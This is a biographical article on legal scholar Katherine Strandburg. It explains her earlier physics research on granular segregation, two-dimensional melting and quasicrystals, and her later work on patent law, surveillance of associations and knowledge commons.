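# Katherine J. Strandburg: from physics research to information law at NYU

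## Physics training and research, 1979 to 1992

Katherine J. Strandburg is an American legal scholar who writes on privacy, patents and automated decision-making. She is the Pauline Newman Professor of Law at New York University and directs the law school's Information Law Institute, according to *Katherine Strandburg*, a profile by the privacy research group EPIC. She was a physicist until 1992. In The Law School Magazine's *Introducing Katherine Strandburg* (2009), she said both careers reflect an interest in how "large-scale, apparently coordinated phenomena emerge from the ground up".

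Strandburg earned a BS in physics from Stanford in 1979, where she received the David S. Levine Award for Excellence in Physics, according to Justia's *Katherine Jo Strandburg*. She completed her PhD at Cornell in 1984. Women earned about eight percent of American physics doctorates at the time. She did postdoctoral work at Carnegie Mellon, then moved to Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. NYU Law's *Katherine Strandburg, intellectual property scholar and former physicist, to join faculty* places her in Argonne's Condensed Matter Theory Group, while Lawfare's *Katherine J. Strandburg* places her in its Materials Science Division. She was also a visiting faculty member in Northwestern's physics department from 1990 to 1992. She left physics for law school because she had become more interested in social problems.

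Lawfare calls her a computational physicist, and her main tool was the Monte Carlo simulation, which studies a system by proposing many random moves and accepting or rejecting each by a fixed rule. The simplest case is a box of identical hard disks, like coins on a table. The program picks a disk at random and proposes a small random shift. It rejects the move if the disk would overlap another and accepts it otherwise. Nicholas Metropolis and his colleagues introduced this rule in 1953 for this same system, according to *Hard-disk computer simulations* (Li, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2022). After enough moves, the program has sampled all the permitted arrangements evenly, and averages over the run match those of a real material at equilibrium.

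When particles attract or repel one another, the rule must also account for energy. The program accepts every move that lowers the energy, and accepts a move that raises it by $\Delta E$ with probability $e^{-\Delta E/kT}$, where $T$ is the temperature and $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. The requirement of "enough moves" caused a great deal of trouble in the study of melting.

### The Brazil nut paper

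While at Carnegie Mellon, Strandburg and three colleagues studied why Brazil nuts tend to end up on top in a shaken can of mixed nuts, even though they are the heaviest and one would expect them to sink. In *Why the Brazil nuts are on top* (Rosato, Strandburg and colleagues, 1987), they reported that a large ball rises through smaller ones even when it is denser than they are.

One familiar explanation is sifting, in which fine grains trickle down through the holes between big ones, as sand does through gravel. Rosato and colleagues explicitly distinguished their effect from sifting, and geometry shows why it must be different. Three equal disks in contact leave a hole that admits a disk at most about 15 percent as wide as each of them. In one run on NJIT's *Brazil Nuts Simulations*, the page of simulations that accompanies the paper, the large disks are only one and a half times as wide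 as the small ones. Each small disk is therefore 67 percent as wide as a large one, too wide to fit through such a hole.

Ordinary Monte Carlo moves treat up and down alike, so simulating a shaken can requires a change to the method. A simple way is to alternate two stages. First the program lifts every particle by the same height, which is the tap. Then it proposes small random shifts as before, but with gravity included in the energy. Raising a one-gram peanut by a millimeter takes about $10^{15}$ times the thermal energy $kT$ at room temperature, so the program practically never accepts an upward move. The particles therefore move down until none can move lower, and the next tap begins. In the NJIT simulations, each tap lifts the particles by between 0.25 and 1.25 times the diameter of a small disk.

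Large disks rise when tapped because small disks fit into the gaps below more often. In a simple example, the small disks are one centimeter wide and the large disk is three centimeters wide. Just after a tap, each one-centimeter place in the row below is empty with probability 1/5, independently of its neighbors. A small disk needs one empty place to drop a row, but the large disk needs three adjacent empty places, which occur with probability $(1/5)^3 = 1/125$. Small disks can therefore drop 25 times as often. Even at the NJIT ratio of one and a half to one, the large disk needs two adjacent places, so a small disk can drop five times as often. Real gaps are not independent, so these numbers only show the direction of the effect. Once a small disk has slipped underneath, the large one cannot fall back to where it was, so it rises with repeated taps.

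This argument does not depend on density, because a rule that accepts any downward move into free space treats a lead ball and a cork ball alike. That fits the finding that dense balls rise too. The model also leaves out friction, speed and the pull of the walls, which were the subject of much of the later work on the problem.

One such addition was convection, in which grains in a shaken container can rise through the middle and return in narrow streams along the walls. Large particles rise with the rest but do not fit into the streams going down. Large particles can also sink. Daniel Hong's group at Lehigh University simulated spheres shaken hard enough to behave like a fluid, in which one kind of sphere could "condense" at the bottom while the other stayed mobile. According to Physics World's *Cracking the Brazil nut problem* (2001), the group found that spheres with twice the diameter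 and twice the mass of the others floated, while those with twice the diameter and six times the mass sank. Doubling a sphere's diameter multiplies its volume by eight, so the spheres that sank were less dense than the small ones. Under the 1987 argument they should have risen, so that argument cannot hold for every way of shaking.

An experiment at the University of Texas at Austin produced both outcomes in a single tube. Matthias Schröter's team shook glass beads 1.4 millimeters wide together with denser brass beads of 2.4 millimeters, 20 times a second, for about 200 hours. The brass sank within the first hour, stayed down until about hour 25, then rose to the top within an hour and remained there (Johnston 2007, *Scuffed spheres rise to the top*). The team attributed the rise to scratches that had increased the friction between the beads, which strengthened convection until it overcame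 gravity. When they polished the beads and repeated the experiment, the brass again stayed down for about 25 hours before rising. This is good evidence for the role of friction, which a rule about overlaps and heights does not include.

Real Brazil nuts are also long, unlike disks. A Manchester group took repeated three-dimensional X-ray scans of a pile of nuts as they sheared it back and forth. The first Brazil nut reached the top tenth of the pile after 70 cycles and two more after 150, while the others stayed stuck near the bottom, according to the University of Manchester's *Scientists crack 'the Brazil-nut' puzzle* (2021). The nuts began lying flat and started to climb only after turning far enough toward the vertical. Science News' *X-ray scans explain how the ‘Brazil nut effect’ works* says this turn lets smaller particles fall in below, which is close to the 1987 mechanism with shape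 added. The gap-filling idea has therefore survived as one of several mechanisms, and which one dominates depends on what is shaken and how.

### Melting in two dimensions

Strandburg's research on nuts got her into the New York Times, but physicists knew her mainly for her work on phase transitions, the points at which the kind of order in a material changes. There are two classes of transition. At a first-order transition, some property such as density jumps, and the two phases can coexist, as ice and water do. At a continuous transition, the order changes without a jump and the phases never coexist. Ordinary three-dimensional solids melt by a first-order transition, but physicists disagreed about how a layer one particle thick melts.

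A flat solid has two kinds of order that it can lose. Positional order means that the location of one row of particles predicts the location of rows far away. Orientational order means that the lines joining neighbors point in the same directions everywhere. Physicists measure orientational order by averaging $e^{6i\phi}$ over a particle's neighbors, where $\phi$ is the angle between a fixed axis and the line to each neighbor. In a perfect triangular lattice, the six neighbors are 60 degrees apart, so the values of $6\phi$ differ by whole turns, all the terms are equal, and the average has magnitude 1. In a liquid, the averages from distant particles cancel out.

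In the late 1970s theorists proposed that a flat solid could lose these two kinds of order separately, passing through an intermediate phase, the "hexatic". Bernard and Krauth (2011), in *Two-step melting in two dimensions*, define the three phases by how quickly each correlation fades with distance:

| Phase | Positional order | Orientational order |
|---|---|---|
| Solid | fades slowly, as a power of distance | persists at any distance |
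| Hexatic | fades exponentially | fades slowly, as a power of distance |
| Liquid | fades exponentially | fades exponentially |

The KTHNY theory, named for Kosterlitz, Thouless, Halperin, Nelson and Young, explains melting through defects called dislocations. A dislocation is the point where an extra row of particles ends. In a warm solid, dislocations come in bound pairs whose effects cancel at a distance. When the pairs separate, rows no longer line up across the sample, but the bonds keep a common direction, and the solid becomes a hexatic. At a higher temperature, each dislocation splits into a particle with five neighbors and another with seven, and the common direction is lost too. In the standard version of the theory, both steps are continuous.

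The evidence over the next ten years was mixed. In *Evidence for an orientationally ordered two dimensional fluid phase*, Frenkel and McTague (1979) simulated particles that attract at a distance and repel up close. Their system lost its resistance to shear at a temperature of about 0.36, in the model's units, but kept its orientational order up to about 0.57, as expected if a hexatic phase lies between the solid and the liquid. Within a year, researchers who ran a Monte Carlo study of the same kind of system concluded that it melted through an ordinary first-order transition. Experimenters meanwhile studied electrons on liquid helium, liquid crystal films and xenon on graphite. *Melting of Two-Dimensional Solids* (Brinkman and Fisher, 1982) surveyed this work for a general scientific readership. In *Experimental observation of two-stage melting* (1987), physicists observed charged microscopic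 spheres in water between two glass plates and saw them melt in two separate stages.

Strandburg reviewed this research in *Reviews of Modern Physics* in 1988, focusing mainly on the computer simulations. She concluded that the nature of the transition was still an open question after a decade of work, and she set out the unresolved issues. She continued to work on the problem, and in 1992 she published a paper on melting with J. Y. Lee, which Bernard and Krauth cite.

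Her caution looks right in hindsight, because the simulations of the time could not have settled the matter. In 1962 Berni Alder and Thomas Wainwright simulated 870 hard disks and found a loop in the curve of pressure against volume. Such a loop is a common sign of a first-order transition, but it can also be an artifact of a small system. Near the transition, hard disks influence one another over roughly a hundred disk radii, and a square box holding 870 of them at that density is only about 62 radii across. Larger boxes required many more moves. Li and colleagues estimate that a simulation of a million disks using the 1953 rule needs more than ten years of processor time to become independent of its starting arrangement. *Large-Scale Simulations of the Two-Dimensional Melting of Hard Disks*, which used more than a million particles, reports that ever larger runs had only produced conflicting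 conclusions.

Bernard and Krauth got past this with a different kind of move, in which one disk slides until it hits another and stops, the disk it hit then slides until it hits a third, and so on down a chain. This was about a hundred times faster than moving disks one at a time and let them bring 1,048,576 disks to equilibrium, in a box that works out to over 2,000 radii across. To check the result, they started one run from a perfect crystal and another from a liquid, and both ended in the same mixed state. Their longest runs took nine months.

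They found that the system is a liquid when disks cover less than 70.0 percent of the area. Between 70.0 and 71.6 percent, liquid and hexatic coexist in separate regions, so the transition between them is first-order. From 71.6 to 72.0 percent the system is purely hexatic, and above that it is a solid, which forms continuously. Each side of the argument Strandburg reviewed was therefore partly right, because the hexatic exists, as KTHNY proposed, but melts into the liquid with a small jump in density, about two percent. Many earlier simulation runs had stopped before the two phases had time to separate. *Hard-disk equation of state* (2012) confirmed the result with three simulation methods.

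This settled the question for hard disks, but there is no single answer for flat materials in general. Particles that repel steeply, almost like hard disks, change from hexatic to liquid with a jump, while softer ones can change continuously. In *Separating Energy and Entropy Contributions to the Hexatic-Liquid Transitions*, Li, Ding and Ma (2026) attribute the difference to competition between energy, which favors a continuous change in the systems they simulated, and entropy, roughly the number of available arrangements, which favors a jump.

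There is now also evidence from a material with strong chemical bonds. In *Hexatic phase in covalent two-dimensional silver iodide*, Bui, Lamprecht and colleagues (2025) heated single layers of silver iodide sealed in graphene under an electron microscope and identified a hexatic phase between about 1125 and 1145 °C. From 1135 °C the local density began to split into two distinct values. This suggests coexisting phases and hence the same mixed pattern as in hard disks, though the authors present this only as the most likely interpretation.

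### Quasicrystals

Strandburg's other subject at Argonne was the quasicrystal, a solid with long-range order whose pattern never repeats and which can have symmetries impossible in ordinary crystals, such as tenfold symmetry. The usual model is the Penrose tiling, in which arrows on the edges of two tile shapes set matching rules for which edges may meet, forcing a pattern without repeats. Real atoms might follow such rules because doing so lowers their energy. Alternatively, as the random-tiling model proposes, the tiles might fit together fairly freely, and the quasicrystal might be favored because so many arrangements produce it. Strandburg, Tang and Jarić (1989), in *Phason elasticity in entropic quasicrystals*, used Monte Carlo simulation to compare a flat system of two kinds of atoms with two sorts of random tiling. The random-tiling model described the atomic system well, and the constant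 rearrangement of tiles did not destroy its slowly fading positional order. Strandburg also studied the energy-based model in *Thermodynamic behavior of a Penrose-tiling quasicrystal* (1990), which starts from a perfect Penrose tiling and assigns the same energy to any broken matching rule. The simulations supported two separate transitions, one for each type of arrow. In 1991 she estimated the entropy of a three-dimensional random tiling at 0.24 ± 0.02 per tile, which means that each added tile multiplies the number of possible arrangements by about 1.27.

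## Law school, practice and DePaul, 1992 to 2009

Strandburg entered the University of Chicago Law School at 35. According to The Law School Magazine, she had realized that she most enjoyed the analytical problem solving in physics, and she wanted to work on social problems instead. As a student she helped reunite a four-year-old girl from Honduras with her mother, a political refugee. She graduated with high honors in 1995 and, according to EPIC, clerked for Judge Richard Cudahy of the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago.

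She also practiced at the law firm Jenner & Block, where she worked on patent and contract disputes over technologies such as telephone billing systems and automobile diagnostic equipment. She is licensed to practice before the US Patent and Trademark Office, according to the Engelberg Center, NYU's center for innovation law. In 2002 she began teaching at DePaul University College of Law. She spent 2007-08 as a visitor at NYU, where she taught a colloquium on innovation policy with Rochelle Dreyfuss, who then held the professorship that Strandburg holds now.

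She gave the magazine examples of the bottom-up order that had interested her in both careers. Her physics examples were order among atoms, in her work on melting and quasicrystals, and among particles, in the Brazil nut paper. Her example from law was scientific collaboration, in which order arises among people.

### Patent citations as a network

Strandburg connected physics and law most directly in *Law and the Science of Networks* (2006), which she wrote with Gábor Csárdi and three other researchers from physics and biophysics. The number of US patents had risen sharply since the early 1980s, possibly because people were inventing faster or in more fields, or because the patent office was accepting smaller advances. To qualify for a patent, an invention must be "nonobvious" to someone with ordinary skill in the field.

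Patents cite earlier patents, so the group treated patents as points in a network and citations as the links between them. Their data covered more than two million patents issued from 1975 to 1999 and about 16 million citations, with updates to 2006. They estimated how likely a patent was to receive another citation, given its age and the number $k$ it already had. They measured age by the number of patents issued since, to correct for growth in the rate of patenting. Among patents of the same age, the chance of another citation grew roughly as $k^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ averaging 1.19. At that value, a patent with ten citations is about 15 times as likely to receive the next one as a patent with a single citation, compared with ten times if $\alpha$ were 1.

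The group then recalculated $\alpha$ for a moving window of 500,000 patents. The value fell slightly during the 1980s and rose from the late 1980s on, so the gap between the most and least citable patents was widening. Strandburg and colleagues thought the most likely reason was that more patents were going to trivial advances, and they suspected a legal test was the cause. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, did not let examiners reject a combination of old inventions as obvious unless something had suggested combining them. The share of its obviousness opinions that cited this test rose from about 10-15 percent in the late 1980s to 40-50 percent in the late 1990s.

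That match in timing is suggestive but weak evidence. The gap could also have widened because the mix of technologies or citation habits changed. Patent examiners supplied 67 percent of all citations in 2001-2003, so a change in their habits could have had a large effect. The group acknowledged such alternatives. Strandburg and others also argued against the test in *KSR v. Teleflex* by filing an amicus brief, a written argument from people who are not parties to a case. In 2007 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the Federal Circuit's rigid use of the test.

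### Inventing for one's own use

The nonobviousness rule denies patents to advances too small to need a reward. In *Users as Innovators* (2008), Strandburg asked whether some larger advances would also happen without a patent.

The usual case for patents assumes that inventors make their money from sales. Developing a product is expensive, and a competitor who copies it can charge less because they avoid that expense. An inventor who expects this may not develop the product at all. A patent lets the inventor stop others from making, using or selling the invention, generally until 20 years after the application. The public pays higher prices as a result, and later inventors may need permission to build on the work.

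Many inventors, however, want to use what they invent. Eric von Hippel, an economist at MIT, had spent years documenting this "user innovation". Users often know things about their own needs that are hard to explain to a manufacturer. In one study that Strandburg cites, builders who modified a type of wall panel on site spent an average of half a day and $153. Getting a solution from the manufacturer would have taken an estimated 44 days and cost at least 100 times as much.

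One of her examples is a racing cyclist who invents a better pedaling mechanism. Suppose the mechanism costs her $500 in parts and time, and riding faster is worth $800 to her. She gains $300 even if every other rider copies it the next day, so she would build it without a patent. A bicycle manufacturer that spent the same $500 would recover it only through sales, which copying would threaten. Strandburg calls the cyclist an "ideal" user innovator, someone for whom the value of using an invention exceeds the cost of developing it, even without a patent or secrecy.

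Patents are also supposed to make inventions public and help them spread. Other riders can see the cyclist's mechanism on the road, so a patent would reveal little. It could even slow the spread, because a racer may want to keep the mechanism from her rivals, unlike a manufacturer, who wants to sell it to as many people as possible. The public gains more when a patent reveals something the inventor could have hidden, such as a factory process. Even then, users often share inventions voluntarily, to build their reputation or because others share in return.

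Strandburg told the magazine that if people are "inventing for reasons that don't need a carrot", patent law should perhaps make exceptions. Offering patents only to people who plan to sell would be impractical, since many inventors have mixed motives. She therefore proposed an exception for one type of use, research.

Patents on research tools, such as microscopes, gene sequencers and genetically modified mice, can give their owners control over the research itself. The owner of a patented genetic marker for a cancer could prevent other laboratories from using it to look for treatments. Courts once tolerated some noncommercial research with patented inventions, but in *Madey v. Duke University* (2002) the Federal Circuit nearly ended this, reasoning that research furthers a university's "business", which includes educating students. Strandburg proposed letting anyone, whether at a university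 or a company, make and use a patented invention for research without a license, though selling it would still require one.

The case for this exemption is clearest for a university scientist who builds a new instrument for analyzing surfaces. She needs it for her experiment, and being first is a large reward, since a rival who gets the instrument three months later may find nothing left to publish. She cannot keep it secret for long, because she has to describe her methods in papers and grant applications, and her students take their knowledge with them when they leave. A patent could even delay disclosure by up to two and a half years, because US law at the time gave inventors a year to apply after first publicizing an invention, and the patent office then kept most applications secret for 18 months. If other laboratories want a polished version, she can still give a manufacturer an exclusive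 license to sell it, so she would lose little under the exemption.

A drug company that invents a laboratory method for finding new drugs is a harder case, because it gains little from the scholarly credit that comes with sharing. If it couldn't stop competitors from using the method, it might keep the method secret or never develop it.

Strandburg answered that a company that wants a method to itself will patent it only if the patent would keep competitors from using it for longer than secrecy would. If the exemption leads the company to choose secrecy, competitors will therefore get the method sooner, for example by inventing it independently. The company would abandon a tool only if a patent offered enough protection to justify the cost and secrecy did not. University researchers might invent many of those tools anyway, and companies that sell tools would keep their protection against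 competing sellers. She conceded that the overall effect on company researchers was uncertain, and that firms that make their money by licensing methods directly to researchers would have less reason to invent them.

Her point about secrecy is persuasive for a company that wants exclusive use. It is less persuasive for a company that would have patented its method and licensed it to other laboratories. Those laboratories could have used the method immediately for a fee, but under the exemption they might have to wait. How much this matters depends on how many companies license their research tools, which cannot be determined by reasoning about incentives.

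As a fallback, she proposed a "double-edged sword" exemption, under which nonprofit researchers could use anyone's patented tools in their research and anyone could use theirs. Companies would still need licenses to use one another's tools, which removes much of the incentive for secrecy. Both versions leave borderline cases, such as a doctor who gives patients a diagnostic test while collecting data on its accuracy. Belgium had recently adopted an exemption about as broad as her main proposal.

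Von Hippel told the magazine that Strandburg was the first legal scholar to analyze what widespread user innovation means for patent doctrine. She extended this work in a 2009 article that, according to the Engelberg Center, argued that the TRIPS agreement, which sets minimum standards for intellectual property worldwide, assumes that inventors sell to a mass market. She proposed giving the World Intellectual Property Organization a broader role in innovation policy, with intellectual property as only one of its tools. In *Users, Patents and Innovation Policy* (2018), she still favored exemptions for users but wrote that patents may be important for some user inventions, such as improved manufacturing processes, that also benefit people who do not use them. While at DePaul, she also began working with Michael Madison and Brett Frischmann on knowledge commons, arrangements by which communities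 share and govern knowledge.

### Records of who talks to whom

Strandburg's other major article of 2008, *Freedom of Association in a Networked World*, was about surveillance. It opens with allegations that the government had gained access to a huge database of domestic phone records, which showed the numbers people called and when. A controversy over the National Security Agency's warrantless wiretapping of international calls had overshadowed these allegations. Strandburg found them as disturbing as the wiretapping, because officials can use such records to map people's associations. She used the term "relational surveillance" for tracking who communicates with whom, rather than what they say.

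Suppose 40 people call the same number on the night before each of six demonstrations. An analyst who hasn't heard the calls can infer that the callers probably belong to one group and that the person they call helps run it.

The law gave such records much less protection than the calls themselves. The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches, and since 1967 the Supreme Court has treated listening in on a phone call as a search, which normally requires a warrant. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the police asked a phone company to record the numbers that a robbery suspect dialed. The Court held that this was not a search, because callers knowingly give those numbers to the company and cannot expect them to stay private. Congress also gave dialed numbers less protection than calls. A judge must find probable cause to suspect a crime before approving a wiretap, but to record the numbers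 someone dials, a government lawyer only has to certify that the information is relevant to a criminal investigation. In 2018 the Court required a warrant for phone location records but did not overrule *Smith*.

Strandburg considered these checks weak and turned to the First Amendment, which protects the freedom to associate. Courts applying it ask whether the government is deterring people from joining together. In the main precedent, *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the state demanded the civil rights organization's membership lists. The Court ruled for the organization because members who had been identified earlier had lost jobs and faced threats, and others would be afraid to join. *First Amendment Limitations on Public Disclosure of Protest Surveillance*, in the *Columbia Law Review*, describes how the Court has since used this right to shield political activists from unchecked government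 collection of information.

Phone records can reveal nearly the same membership list without anyone asking the group for it. A frightened member has no reason to care whether the government got her name from the group's files or from the phone company. The reasoning in *Smith*, which depends on what a caller has told the company, therefore does not resolve the First Amendment claim.

An obstacle is that people rarely know when someone is analyzing their phone records, whereas a group knows when a state demands its membership list. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court turned away activists who said an Army surveillance program had chilled their political activity, because they showed no more specific harm. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, discussed Strandburg's arguments in a report on social networks and added that privacy rules restricting the flow of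 information can also burden freedom of association, since people use these networks to associate. This is less of a problem for Strandburg's proposal, which restricts the government's analysis of records and leaves people free to communicate.

In 2013 Edward Snowden's leaks confirmed that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. Strandburg returned to the subject the next year with "Membership Lists, Metadata, and Freedom of Association's Specificity Requirement". Metadata are the records of a communication, not its content. Specificity had already mattered in the Supreme Court's older association cases. In *Shelton v. Tucker* (1960), for instance, the Court struck down an Arkansas requirement that teachers list every organization they had belonged to in the past five years. It accepted that the state could investigate whether teachers were fit for their jobs, but found that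 the requirement covered too many associations with no bearing on that question. The same objection applies to bulk collection of phone records, since nearly all the calls have nothing to do with terrorism.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency that reviews counterterrorism programs, invited Strandburg to speak on a panel at its May 2015 public meeting, according to NYU. The subject was Executive Order 12333, which governs much of the country's foreign intelligence gathering. That same month, a federal appeals court in New York held that the American Civil Liberties Union could bring a First Amendment claim against the government's phone records program, because any chilling effect begins when the government collects the records. But the court decided the case on the ground that Congress had never authorized the program. In June, Congress voted to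 end the bulk collection of domestic phone records but did not change surveillance under the executive order.

The Supreme Court has since strengthened the right that Strandburg relied on. In 2021 it struck down a California rule that made charities disclose their donors to the state. The law firm Wiley explained in *Supreme Court Reaffirms First Amendment Protection For Associational Privacy* (2021) that the government must now show that such a demand is narrowly tailored to an important interest. In April 2026 the Court unanimously held that a subpoena for donor information burdens a nonprofit's freedom of association as soon as the government issues it, because the subpoena itself deters donors. Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Strandburg's old firm, summarize the ruling in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport*.

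This supports her view that demanding information about associations is itself harmful. But the nonprofit had received a subpoena, and the ACLU had learned of the phone records program from a leak. People whose records the government analyzes in secret usually have no such evidence, so *Laird* remains an obstacle for them.

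## NYU, the Information Law Institute and shared knowledge, from 2009

Strandburg joined the NYU law faculty as a professor in July 2009. Justia's dates suggest that she became the Alfred B. Engelberg Professor of Law in 2013, and it lists her as faculty director of the Information Law Institute from July 2016. EPIC and the Iowa Law Review now call her the Pauline Newman Professor of Law, although Lawfare and NYU's Engelberg Center still give the Engelberg title. The Newman chair honors an NYU law graduate who became a Federal Circuit judge in 1984.

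The institute supports research on privacy, AI and related subjects, and trains students and younger researchers. According to its staff page, NYU School of Law's *People*, its former directors include Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology who also founded its Privacy Research Group. The institute has held conferences on student privacy, trade secrets in algorithmic systems, explaining algorithms (2017), and obfuscation, which means feeding false or confusing data to anyone tracking you. In June 2026 it held a workshop on AI and fiduciary duties, such as the loyalty and care a lawyer owes a client.

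The Privacy Research Group meets weekly to discuss unfinished work, so it generally admits only people who can attend regularly, according to NYU School of Law's *Privacy Research Group*. In September 2026 Aileen Nielsen presented a comparison of the privacy laws that 23 states had passed since 2018. About 90 percent of the text of a typical definition or consumer right also appeared in another state's law, compared with about 80 percent for a typical obligation on companies, so legislatures copied a little less where the rules cost businesses money.

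Strandburg still teaches the innovation policy colloquium. In spring 2026 she and Michal Shur-Ofry devoted it to law and complex systems, according to the Privacy Research Group. One guest was Albert-László Barabási, a physicist known for a model of networks in which well-connected points attract more links, much as heavily cited patents attract more citations.

### Patents on medical tests

In 2011 Strandburg took her concerns about patents and research to the Supreme Court, in a case about drug doses. Thiopurines treat autoimmune diseases such as Crohn's disease, but people break them down at different rates, so a dose that is too weak for one patient can be toxic for another. Prometheus Laboratories controlled patents on a way of adjusting the dose. A doctor gives the drug and then measures one of its breakdown products in the patient's blood. A level below about 230 picomoles per 800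 million red blood cells suggests that the dose may be too low, and one above about 400 that it may be too high. The Mayo Clinic had been buying Prometheus's test, but in 2004 it announced its own, and Prometheus sued.

Strandburg wrote an amicus brief in *Mayo v. Prometheus* for medical associations including the American Medical Association and the American College of Medical Genetics. The associations argued that patents on the body's natural responses to treatment would create a "vast thicket of exclusive rights" over data that doctors need. For example, if a doctor ordered a panel of ten blood markers and a different company owned the use of each one to guide treatment, she could need ten licenses to act on one laboratory report.

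The Court ruled unanimously for Mayo in 2012. Justice Stephen Breyer reasoned that the relationship between the blood level and the right dose was a law of nature, which no one can patent, and that doctors already performed the remaining steps. The opinion made limited use of Strandburg's brief. Prometheus had warned that without patents, researchers would have less reason to look for new diagnostic tests. Breyer quoted the medical associations to show that experts disagreed, and left it to Congress to write more specific rules if it wanted them. The brief helped to offset Prometheus's policy argument, but the ruling rested on the Court's earlier cases about laws of nature.

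Prometheus's warning still has supporters. In 2019 the Federal Circuit applied *Mayo* to reject a patent on a test for one form of myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. Judge Newman, for whom Strandburg's chair is named, dissented and argued that such rulings discourage the development of new tests without benefiting the public. Strandburg's work on user innovation offers a partial answer, because a hospital laboratory that needs a test for its own patients may develop it anyway. This argument is weaker for tests that require large and expensive clinical trials.

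### How communities share knowledge

"Legal but Unacceptable" (2014), by Strandburg, is about a dispute in the 1990s in which an eye surgeon sued a colleague over a patented incision for cataract surgery. Doctors already had their own rules against restricting one another's methods. The American Medical Association condemned patents on medical procedures, and in 1996 Congress made most such patents unenforceable against doctors. Strandburg, Michael Madison and Brett Frischmann had begun to study community rules like the doctors' while she was at DePaul.

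In *The Knowledge Commons Framework*, Strandburg, Frischmann and Madison (2017) use "knowledge commons" to mean a community's arrangement for sharing knowledge, not the knowledge itself. Such arrangements usually have rules. Roller derby skaters, for instance, have kept a shared roster of their stage names so that no two skaters use the same one.

The idea comes from Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who won the Nobel Prize in economics in 2009 for her research on how communities manage fisheries, forests and pastures. She found many communities that had kept shared resources from ruin by making and enforcing rules themselves. Economists had often assumed that people would ruin anything they shared. Suppose ten herders use one meadow, and an extra cow earns its owner $100 but eats enough grass to cost each of the ten $15. The owner gains $85, so he adds the cow, although the group loses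 $50. If everyone does the same, the meadow is soon bare. The usual remedies were to divide the meadow into private plots or put the government in charge. To compare the communities that made their own rules, Ostrom and her colleagues developed a standard set of questions about the resource, the people, the rules they actually followed and the results.

The standard argument for patents is similar, but the problem is copying rather than overgrazing, and the remedies are patents or government funding. Strandburg and her co-authors thought this argument left out the many groups that create and share knowledge in other ways. But they could not reuse Ostrom's questions unchanged, because knowledge differs from natural resources such as pasture.

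Unlike a meadow, knowledge has to be produced before anyone can share it, so the researcher has to ask why people contribute. They may do it for money, out of curiosity or to impress their peers. Using knowledge also leaves just as much for everyone else. Herders have good reason to keep strangers off their meadow, but a group that keeps a cure to itself may do others great harm without saving anything. The time and money needed to produce knowledge are still scarce, and so is the credit for it, since laboratories that can all use the same genetic sequence cannot all be first to publish it.

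Knowledge has no natural boundaries either, so people create them by keeping secrets or writing patent claims. The members of a knowledge commons usually come together because of a shared interest, so who they are partly determines what they make. In *Knowledge Commons Past, Present, and Future*, Madison (2024) gives the example of Wikipedia, one of whose main products is its own community. For this reason the three authors treat the resource, the members and the rules as shaping one another, whereas Ostrom's framework treated them as separate starting points. They also ask about a group's history and the stories its members tell about it, since people may share for reasons that a cost-benefit calculation would leave out.

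| Subject | Main questions for each case |
|---|---|
| Background | What is the legal and cultural setting? Would the resource be patented, copyrighted or open by default? |
| Resources | What do people pool, how do they create or obtain it, and what skills and technology does it take? |
| Members | Who belongs, in what roles, and how open is the group to others? |
| Goals | What is the group trying to do, what stands in its way, and how did it begin? |
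| Governance | Who decides, and how are they chosen? What formal rules, informal norms, penalties and laws apply? |
| Outcomes | What are the benefits, costs and risks, for members and for outsiders? |

One case in the 2017 book *Governing Medical Knowledge Commons* is a network of doctors who study mitochondrial diseases. Mitochondria produce more than 90 percent of the energy the body needs, and when they fail, almost any organ can suffer. There are few treatments, and most work only partly. The diseases are rare, so doctors at different clinics have to pool their patients to run a large study.

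By default, however, each doctor controls access to her own patients. Suppose a trial needs 100 people with the same disease, and 17 clinics treat eight each, for a total of 136. A doctor who keeps her eight patients out of the trial can publish a small study under her own name, while in the trial she would be one author among many. If most doctors do this, the trial will have too few patients to go ahead. In *The North American Mitochondrial Disease Consortium*, Strandburg, Frischmann and Madison (2017) identify this temptation to hoard patients, along with competition for funding and authorship, as a problem for rare disease research generally. The consortium set out to build a shared patient registry and a store of tissue and DNA samples, and it lends statisticians and data experts to participating doctors.

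The registry raised a problem that herders do not have, because one of its purposes is to standardize the diagnosis of mitochondrial disease, but doctors need to agree on who has the disease before they can decide which patients belong in the registry. According to the consortium's mission statement, some practitioners fail to recognize the disease, while others assume that any sufficiently complicated disorder must be mitochondrial. Strandburg and her co-authors had earlier studied a consortium for urea cycle disorders, which had relatively well-accepted diagnostic criteria and a longer history of cooperation. Both groups belonged to the same federal program, so the program's rules alone cannot explain why the mitochondrial group was less established.

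The mitochondrial specialists knew one another well. Thirteen of the 19 people who wrote the field's 2015 consensus statement on diagnosis and care belonged to the consortium, as did every past president of the field's professional society. This probably discourages hoarding, since a doctor who refuses to share will meet the same colleagues elsewhere. It also gives a small group a lot of influence over what counts as the disease.

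The consortium also relied heavily on the government. Its founders at Columbia University first proposed it when the federal program began in 2003, failed to win funding in the first two rounds, and got partial support in 2010 from the economic stimulus law. The National Institutes of Health requires consortia in the program to run at least two clinical studies, train researchers and work with a patient organization, and it assigns its own scientists to them. The community therefore manages something that the government pays for and partly designs, whereas Ostrom presented community management as an alternative to both private ownership and government control.

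One case can support only limited conclusions. The team interviewed 22 people, observed a half-day meeting and ran a survey that drew 19 responses, too few for meaningful statistics. Two interviewees were officers of a patient foundation, but no one was interviewed as a patient, and only one interviewee was a mitochondrial specialist from outside the consortium. The study therefore covers the people who run the consortium well but has little evidence from anyone it might have excluded or failed.

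Strandburg, Frischmann and Madison's remedy is to ask the same questions in many cases and compare the answers. In *Governing Knowledge Commons: An Appraisal*, they count 26 case studies in the first two books. Madison argues that scholars often generalize too broadly from one very large case, and that case studies can support general claims if there are enough of them and researchers collect the evidence in similar ways. But he acknowledges that nobody knows how many are enough, that the work is slow, and that most law professors have no training in it. About 15 years after the project began, he still considered it an open question how far successes such as Wikipedia and Linux generalize. More cases will also not help much if researchers mainly pick groups that have survived, and Madison says they should look for harmful and failed arrangements too.

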